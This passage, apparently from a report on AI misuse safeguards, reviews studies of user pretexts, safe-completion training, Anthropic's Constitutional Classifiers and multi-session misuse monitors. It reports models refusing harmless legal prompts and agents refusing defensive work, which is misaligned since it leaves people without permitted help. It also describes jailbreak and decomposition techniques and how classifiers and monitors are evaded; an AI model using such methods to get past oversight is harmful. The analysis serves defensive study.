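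Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when they were asking for something sensitive, which would raise the refusal rate even if the claim itself had no effect. Campbell and colleagues addressed this by removing the claims from refused prompts and trying again, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence, though a second attempt at a refused prompt will sometimes succeed by chance. Their most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts containing both a claim and words such as "exploit", is weak because the published rates imply that only about ten prompts contained both.

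Those rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts mentioned authorisation, far below the 60% in the invented example. Students in a hurry may explain themselves less than other professionals do. But if honest users elsewhere mention authorisation just as rarely, the claim is a sign of malice if more than about 6% of attackers make it.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the backfire. A justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or models may have learned that jailbreaks often contain false claims of authorisation. The second would be a crude form of the Bayesian adjustment, because the model would be treating a claim that is often false as evidence of a jailbreak.

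*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for choosing between these explanations. The study gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime, then repeated the prompts with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Three of the models refused significantly more often when the statement was added. The fourth, Qwen 3, had refused only 21 prompts without it and showed no significant change. Two of the four models refused more when the user claimed a legal role than when the user openly told them to ignore their restrictions.

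The effect also varied by language. Adding the supreme court claim raised the rate at which Apertus, a model with eight billion parameters, refused prompts about violence from 2% to 32% in French, but only from 1% to 2% in German. If the model were estimating the user's honesty, its estimate should not depend so heavily on the language. The result fits better with Kucherenko and colleagues' suggestion that the prompts are already close to the boundary of what the models have learned to refuse, and that the extra words push them over it.

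The same problem appeared in real documents. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the English versions of 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme court claim added, it refused 69.0%, even though a court employee would have good reason to work with such texts. Since all the material was harmless, the study measures only false refusals. It doesn't show whether the claim would also have made the model more likely to refuse an impostor's harmful request.

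In these experiments, the effect of a claim varied by model, subject and language, and no study found a model that reliably gave claims the weight they deserve. Attackers can exploit this variation by trying another story or another model. Honest users can do the same, but they may not know that their explanation caused a refusal.

### Judging the answer

One response to this problem is to judge a request by how much harm the answer could do rather than by whether the user is honest. OpenAI adopted this approach, called safe-completion training, for GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues say it trains the model to be as helpful as possible without breaking the company's safety policy.

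The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which a reasoning model has consulted the written policy and then chosen one of three responses. It can answer fully, give only general guidance that nobody could act on directly, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative. In the second stage, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. One automatic grader gives the answer a safety score, *s*, and another gives it a helpfulness score, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

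*r* = *h* × *s*

To use invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and refers the user to proper training might get 0.6 and 1, which gives a reward of 0.6. The model learns to give the most useful answer that is still safe. A convincing story does not make dangerous instructions any safer, so in principle they should no longer be rewarded because of it.

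OpenAI still gives some weight to intent. Under its policy, if a user states a clear wish to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. It makes sense to treat such a statement as evidence but not a claim of good intentions, because honest people rarely say they want to blow up a building, while attackers have every reason to claim they mean well.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. To isolate the effect of the training, they built two models that differed only in whether they had learned to refuse or to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness, mainly because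 it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model only refused. When people compared the two models on prompts about illegal activity, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's.

The gains were larger between OpenAI's actual products. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. But these models differ in much more than their safety training, so not all of the gains can be attributed to the method.

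OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and no test added a false identity to an otherwise unchanged request. The tests show that answers became safer when intent was unclear, but they don't directly measure how much less effective pretexts have become.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test that is closer to this question. It gave 20 models from several developers 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the purpose is benign, ambiguous or malicious. GPT-5.4, which the paper describes as having had safe-completion training, had the highest average score for help that stayed within safe limits. It still gave unsafe answers to some ambiguous prompts, even though it often chose a limited answer or a refusal when asked separately how it should respond to them.

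General answers were also less safe than OpenAI's approach might suggest. Averaged over the 20 models, answers to ambiguous prompts that stayed on the risky subject but avoided detail were unsafe 58% of the time, no better than direct answers at 52%. A general explanation can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. When models changed the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail, only 19% of answers were unsafe. In about a quarter of cases, paraphrasing an ambiguous prompt changed whether the answer was safe. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic grader that produced them agreed with human raters less well on ambiguous prompts than on clear ones.

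Even if the method worked perfectly, it would disadvantage professionals. GPT-5 withheld the electrical values and the calculation when given the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered. It suggested consulting the manufacturer's data, following fire-safety standards and working under a licensed pyrotechnician, and it offered a circuit template without numbers. This is sensible advice for an amateur, but a licensed pyrotechnician already knows it and needs the numbers.

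This loss could easily be missed by OpenAI's helpfulness scores. An answer that provides suitable alternatives gets 3 points out of 4 even if it omits the one figure the user wanted. The human reviewers judged answers to other people's questions and did not have to use them for a job. Neither measure shows how often a professional had to look elsewhere for an answer.

While responding to an attack in July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face switched to open-weight models after frontier AI agents refused to help with critical defensive work, according to Saebo and colleagues. Those refusals may not have come from safe-completion training, but they show how losing detailed answers can affect a defender.

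Better grading of answers can't remove this problem, because an arsonist would need the same numbers as a licensed pyrotechnician. An AI system could tell the two apart only with evidence that is harder to fake than a written claim, such as a checked credential.

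## How does an automatic classifier judge a disguised request?

A misuse classifier can ignore the user's story and block a subject for everyone when few people have a good reason to ask about it, as with instructions for making nerve agents. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented systems of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a second version that needs much less computation.

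### From written rules to a trained classifier

The process begins with a constitution, Anthropic's name for a list of plain-English rules about restricted and permitted subjects. It is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. The published example for the classifiers, on chemical weapons, restricts conversations about acquiring, producing or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also restricts advice on evading export controls and suppliers' checks.

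A second list gives permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, the properties of household products and how fireworks get their colours. Sharma and colleagues call this list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. It also includes some harmful subjects unrelated to chemical weapons, such as ransomware and fake identity cards. The classifier is trained on examples of these so that it flags only chemical weapons requests, which means the provider needs other safeguards for the other harmful subjects.

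Next, a language model without safety training uses the lists to write questions on every subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes refusals because they would make the training data worse. Since this process doesn't need examples from real attackers, Anthropic can revise a rule and quickly generate new data when attacks change.

The researchers then vary the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that come before the user's message, rewriting questions in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these methods. Each version keeps its original label because its meaning hasn't changed. A question about purifying a nerve agent is still harmful in French, in slang or inside a story. The researchers also give a language model descriptions of known attack techniques and have it invent new attacks, including some that take several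 messages. They add harmless questions from contractors as examples of ordinary use for the classifiers.

Anthropic uses this data to train two classifiers, both of which are language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and predicts whether it is harmful. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because a coded answer could get past the second classifier.

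The output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

*p*(*y* = 1 | first *t* tokens)

Here *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training penalises the classifier at every position *t* for the gap between its estimate and *y*, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer from its beginning. Later in training, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces the current one. This matches the system in use, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer.

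The system sometimes cuts off an answer only after showing harmful information. In a test of 10,000 attacks, this happened in 117 answers.

### How the first version performed

Anthropic first tested a prototype with red teamers, people a company authorises to attack its system. It invited 405 of them to a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active and estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

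The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a bug that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Classifiers also miss requests when they aren't switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that an 11-month gap in coverage had left those chats without the company's bioweapon classifiers.

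Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards to see what each layer contributed. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. This is a large fall, but most of these prompts were poor attacks even without safeguards. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

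Partial protection could matter a lot if building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. If an unrestricted model gives the user a 95% chance of success at each step, the whole process succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Their best red teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they assume an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time. The rest of the time, they assume the attacker gets half the detail and has a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the whole process succeeds with probability 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million.

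The researchers offer this calculation as an illustration, and it ignores that a person who fails at one step can ask again. The 60% also comes from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so a more usable system might let more through.

The next version had looser thresholds, smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The paper gives the same percentages for 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, so it is unclear exactly how many prompts the percentages are based on.

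In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The rise was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it probably affected students and chemists more than other users. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

Unlike a fixed set of synthetic attacks, people can adapt when an attempt fails. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and asked people to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It later offered $10,000 for the first success on all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Of the 13,960 people who tried the system, Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one question. They held more than 300,000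 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful techniques included using codes, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and role-playing.

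The public test was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same target. They found a universal jailbreak within a week, although nobody had found one in the longer private bounty.

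### Reading the question and the answer together

The first version's output classifier saw the answer without the question, so an attacker could get the model to write an answer that looked harmless by itself. For example, the attacker could ask the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with ordinary words. Attackers could also scatter pieces of a harmful request through a harmless text, which made the request harder for the input classifier to recognise.

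These disguises also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied two attacks of this general kind to a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

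Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then reads the answer in small batches, each together with everything that came before it. If the prompt sets up a code, the classifier has the key when it reads the answer. A request split into scattered pieces may also become recognisable once the model starts reassembling it.

In red teaming, the researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier runs a larger model over every answer, so it uses about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

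### A cheap first check

To reduce this overhead, Anthropic used a cascade, a two-stage check like OpenAI's. A classifier that needs little compute sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a simple formula for the average cost:

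average cost = cost of first stage + (share of traffic sent on × cost of second stage)

Suppose the first stage uses 2% as much compute as the main model and sends 5% of traffic to a second stage that uses 25%. The average is 2% + (0.05 × 25%), or 3.25%. Running the larger second-stage classifier on all traffic would use 25%.

The first stage accounts for most of that 3.25% because it runs on every exchange, even though it uses much less compute per exchange than the second. Similarly, in Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier was about a third of the size of the second but used about 77% of the compute, because it sent on only about 10% of traffic.

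A cascade also gives attackers a new target, the first stage, because any harmful exchange it lets through never reaches the second. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93% overall. Anthropic therefore set its first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red teaming.

### Linear probes

A linear probe makes the first stage much cheaper by using calculations that the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. These numbers also carry information about what the text means. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

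*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a probability. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Cunningham and Wei's team estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

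The probe has to score every token, but the labels describe only whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though it is harmless.

The researchers changed the training in two ways to prevent this. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual word can't get a whole answer flagged. They also gave most weight to the places where the probe's score for harm was highest. The probe can then give the innocent opening of a harmful conversation a low score with little penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. A high score in a harmless conversation still carries a heavy penalty.

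On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### Why two detectors can beat one

The final system uses the probe twice. The probe first checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines both scores:

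final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an invented example, the system blocks anything with a final score above 0. The classifier gives a disguised request −1, which is slightly on the harmless side, but the probe gives it +3. The final score is 1.2, so the system blocks a request that the classifier alone would have missed. A harmless chemistry question gets +1 from the probe, which would have been enough to block it, but −4 from the classifier. Its final score is −1.25, and the user gets an answer.

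Combining a probe with a classifier only helps if the two tend to make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two separate classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

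Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. Cunningham and Peng's team was more cautious in its earlier study, noting that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly and that a probe might be less robust because it is part of the model under attack. The red teaming of the combined system was therefore an important test.

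### Results for the combined system

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran the system in December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

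The paper compares four systems. The first is the researchers' own implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute, relative to first generation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
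| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The vulnerability counts are small, so the final system's result might be partly luck. Red teamers found one vulnerability in it, compared with about four expected at the first generation's rate. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

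The saving in compute is clearer, although published figures differ. The abstract in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports a 40-fold reduction and a refusal rate of 0.05%. Another abstract on the conference's website reports a 5.4-fold reduction and a refusal rate of 0.036%. Both use the single exchange classifier as the baseline, but the second abstract's figures are for the cascade without probes. The final system's saving is about 29-fold relative to the first generation, which used less compute than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% is the classifiers' compute relative to that of running Claude Opus 4.0 itself.

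The improvement in refusals depends even more on the baseline. Anthropic describes a refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the researchers' own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones but used much less compute.

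Determined experts can still break such defences, as some did with the cascade without probes, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Rare attacks among millions of exchanges

Even a very low false positive rate affects many people. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| False positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are correct |
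|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | About 38,000 | 95 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 95 | 1.9%, or 1 in 54 |

The lower rate spares about 33,000 harmless exchanges without missing additional harmful ones, but about 53 of every 54 flags are still wrong. If the flag only blocks one answer, the damage may be small. But a provider that banned an account after every flag would mostly ban innocent people. A wider safety margin, like the one on Claude Fable 5, makes these numbers worse.

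The example simplifies the evidence. The 95% comes from synthetic attacks on the first version, and real attackers may do better or worse. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the second version flagged, including any real attacks. It is close to the false positive rate only because harmful exchanges are so rare.

### Why a story counts for less

A pretext can exploit a model's competing objectives, but a classifier only scores the text, and its training never rewards helping a user who has a good reason.

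The rules also make little allowance for a cover story. The chemical weapons constitution restricts subjects and makes no exception for people who say they are licensed chemists. Many training examples present a harmful question in different framings and keep the harmful label. If this works as intended, the classifier learns to ignore the framing. The bulk mailer in the Cisco Talos logs argued with his assistant, but a user can't argue with a classifier because it doesn't reply. The user can only try again and see whether the request is still blocked.

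This is a reasonable inference from how Anthropic builds the classifiers, but neither bounty measured how a false identity changes a request's score. Role-play succeeded in the public test, which is a reason to be cautious about the inference. The classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt, so a story could lower the prompt's score if similar stories usually appeared in harmless training examples.

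The newer design may have made it easier, in one respect, for a pretext to influence the classifier. An output classifier receives only the answer, but an exchange classifier needs the conversation to interpret coded answers, so it also gets the user's story. The story can affect the probe indirectly too, because the main model's activations reflect the whole conversation. The red-teaming results suggest that the extra context does more good than harm overall, but they don't show its effect on pretexts in particular.

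Anthropic now also has Claude assess conversations for misuse, in addition to using classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude then states whether the conversation may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

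At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 flags, which is far too many for automatic blocking but may be useful for deciding what to review first. The method has an advantage over refusal training because the model can assess the conversation without also having to help the user. However, the same model received the user's story, so a convincing pretext might affect both its response and its assessment. The 78% measures agreement between two automatic judges, so it wouldn't reflect this problem if the pretext had also misled the stronger classifier.

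Judging the content works best when the content would be dangerous for almost anyone to have. It fails when the harm depends entirely on whether the user has permission, as with a program that tries thousands of passwords on a login page.

More synthetic examples would not solve this, because authorised and unauthorised requests can be identical. A rule could instead restrict password testing "without the owner's permission", and some classifiers do read a written policy like this each time they judge a request. They would interpret the rule correctly, but in many conversations the only evidence of permission would be the user's own claim, which they would still have to assess.

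## How is deception detected when no single message reveals it?

Even if nobody can check a user's claim at first, it may be easier to judge later, once there is a record of what the user did next. Suppose a man asks an AI system to improve his dating profile and mentions that he is shy. A few days later he asks for a translation of an affectionate message, because his girlfriend speaks Portuguese. Then he asks for help telling her about his mother's hospital bill, and later how people send money between countries. Each request is harmless if his story is true. If he has told forty women about the same bill, he is committing fraud, but no single conversation shows this because each mentions only one woman.

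A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't detect this fraud, because no single exchange contains the evidence. Attackers can also create this situation on purpose by splitting a forbidden task into parts that a filter would allow, which researchers call a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured how much this helps attackers, using 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weaker model split the questions into innocuous parts, gave them to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the figure rose to 45.3%. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the weaker model alone did little better than guessing.

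The same researchers tested whether Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, could recognise the parts one at a time. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

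### Carrying suspicion forward

The simplest remedy is to remember how suspicious the earlier messages were. A monitor can keep a running total that fades with time:

running risk = 0.8 × previous running risk + score of the new message

In an invented example, the monitor blocks a conversation when the total passes 80. Four messages that score 30 each raise the total to 30, 54, 73 and 89, so the monitor blocks the conversation at the fourth. An average would have stayed at 30 however many such messages followed. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on filters for conversations, cites an analysis that found averaging "insufficient by construction".

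But the total for an honest security researcher whose messages score 20 each would also exceed 80 at the eighth message. The man with the hospital bill might score 5 each time, and his total would never exceed 25. A running total works when every step is slightly suspicious, but a good pretext can make each step look ordinary.

*THRD* (2026) describes a defence that also assesses where the conversation is heading, including whether the subject is becoming more sensitive and whether earlier steps are building towards something harmful. It evaluates each answer too, but only after the user has received it, and uses the result when judging the next message. This delay is deliberate, on the reasoning that a single partly helpful answer rarely does the whole harm.

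These methods need only the current conversation, so they can act quickly, but a user can escape them by starting a new one. Brown and Sabbaghi's team therefore tried to judge users by their whole history. They first had a classifier read each user's most recent prompts (fewer than 100). This worked until the simulated attackers sent so many harmless prompts that the revealing ones were no longer among those it read.

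The researchers then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and gave them to the classifier together. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the classifier has to be able to relate the prompts to one another. Harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably, and the method works only if the provider can trace all the prompts to one user.

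### Summaries of summaries

A busy account can produce more text in a month than a model can read at once. Hierarchical summarisation handles this by having a model summarise each exchange and then summarise those summaries together. For an account with 2,000 exchanges, the first pass could produce 2,000 short notes, the second could condense them into 20 summaries, and a final pass could read all 20. If forty of the notes mentioned a mother's hospital bill, each with a different woman's name, the repetition would be hard to miss.

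*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the method on AI agents that operate a computer as a person would. These agents are harder to monitor than a chatbot because a single click reveals little about its purpose. Summarising in levels improved detection, and it helped more with a stronger monitor. The monitors were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

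The provider has to store the text, or at least the first summaries, long enough for a pattern to form. Like other reviews of stored traffic, this method usually comes too late to withhold the first answers. Its mistakes come from details the summaries leave out. For example, if they omit the women's names, forty frauds look like one man's long correspondence about a sick parent.

A summary can also make a pretext more convincing. If a user claims to be testing a client's server and the first model writes in its summary that "a penetration tester examined a client's server", the next model receives an unverified claim stated as fact. To prevent this, the first model would have to record who made the claim and whether anything supported it.

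### Finding accounts that belong together

An attacker with several accounts can divide a task among them so that no account's history looks suspicious. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack to test defences against it. One model had the real goal, a difficult hacking challenge, and gave parts of it to separate GPT-5.2 agents, disguised as ordinary engineering work. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks that split a task within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread across accounts.

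Their defence looks for related conversations while the traffic is arriving. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. A second program turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares this list, *e*, with the centre *c* of each existing cluster of conversations and finds the closest:

closest cluster = the one with the largest *e* · *c*

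Each new conversation joins the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new one if even that cluster is too different. Each cluster keeps a record of its most suspicious conversations. When a cluster contains enough suspicious conversations and their combined score passes a threshold, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request. The model also reviews any request that is suspicious by itself but not suspicious enough to refuse outright.

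Clustering reduces the number of comparisons each new request needs. If a million earlier conversations were grouped into 1,000 clusters, for example, that number would fall from a million to 1,000. In the experiments, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor, and the system detected distributed attacks about 30% earlier. During two months of red teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers had reused similar prompts on several accounts.

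The simulated traffic contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, but a real service would have far more. The advantage over the ordinary monitor narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, so the 30% may overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers also counted every hacking challenge as misuse, even though real entrants work on such challenges legitimately.

Parts of the same plan can also be hard to link because they may have little in common. A dating profile and a question about bank transfers would normally land in different clusters. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place the parts of a harmful plan close together even when their subjects differ. A second model, which they left unchanged, compares the ordinary meanings of the requests to help keep the system from flagging people who merely share an interest.

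TwinGate uses no account information, on the assumption that attackers can change accounts at will. It detected more than 76% of harmful plans absent from its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%, which is low for a method without that information. However, language models wrote the split requests, and human attackers may divide their work differently.

Clustering can stop an attack in progress, but only after the provider has answered the first parts and enough others have arrived. It also needs the most data of any of these methods because it compares conversations from unconnected users. A typical false positive would be a class of students who send nearly identical questions the night before a deadline.

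### Checking the story against the conduct

A pretext also implies something about what the user will do next. Someone testing a home network should have a handful of devices, and a bug-bounty hunter should stay within the published scope. In the Cisco Talos logs, the user who claimed to be testing protection for home networks later seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions. A monitor that had recorded the original claim could have compared it with this later activity. A similar comparison can reveal a stolen account if its new user behaves unlike its owner.

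Comparing a user's claim with their later actions requires a record of both, and agents provide a much more detailed record of actions than chatbots do. This method can't detect deception until the user's actions depart from the claim. It will also wrongly flag honest people whose plans change, such as a security tester whose client adds another server to the contract.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested something close to this, using monitors that judged what an agent did but didn't specifically look for contradictions with the user's story. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. For each harmful task, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the final goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message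 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late.

The table gives results for one monitoring model, Gemma 4, when it may flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
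| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages from the conversation that a first model picked out | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Monitors that read the whole conversation caught most of the tasks that a single message didn't reveal. But even the best monitor flagged only about half of them at the right time, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may still prevent the harm, but a reviewer who opens the case will find no harmful act to confirm. For one of the 21 early flags that the researchers inspected, nothing before the flag was harmful.

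On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A provider searching for malicious accounts might disagree, since the user had still asked for something harmful.

These rates are probably optimistic. Harmful conversations are so rare in real traffic that a service would need a much stricter limit than 10%, and would therefore miss more attacks. The researchers also chose the thresholds for the timing results using the test data. When they set thresholds in advance, Gemma's timing scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the conversations, and the main tests included no attacker who was trying to defeat the monitor.

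### What investigators can piece together

All these methods produce flags that someone has to interpret. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says a person still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. An investigator can also check facts outside the conversations, such as who registered a server or whether a supposed client exists.

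Anthropic needed ten days to map the GTG-1002 espionage campaign after detecting it. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, so it can have investigated only a small fraction of them that closely. Investigators may also never see a campaign that the automatic systems fail to flag.

GTG-10007, an espionage operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, is the clearest example of why it helps to look across sessions. Its Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group stole student data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and took citizens' names, phone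 numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The operators divided the work into parallel streams. One took security products apart to find unknown flaws, as the products' makers also do. Another surveyed the networks of foreign governments. A group of 13 agents collected public material, including American military contract notices, much as an analyst at a research institute might. Other streams developed malware and carried out the intrusions. Within a stream, a lead agent often divided a task among many subagents, so a single agent's conversation could contain very little of the plan.

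The connections between the streams were much more incriminating. One stream produced working exploits for several types of network equipment, and another tried to break into government organisations' equipment of the same types. Someone who saw only the first stream might reasonably have taken it for product research. The streams also shared tools and infrastructure.

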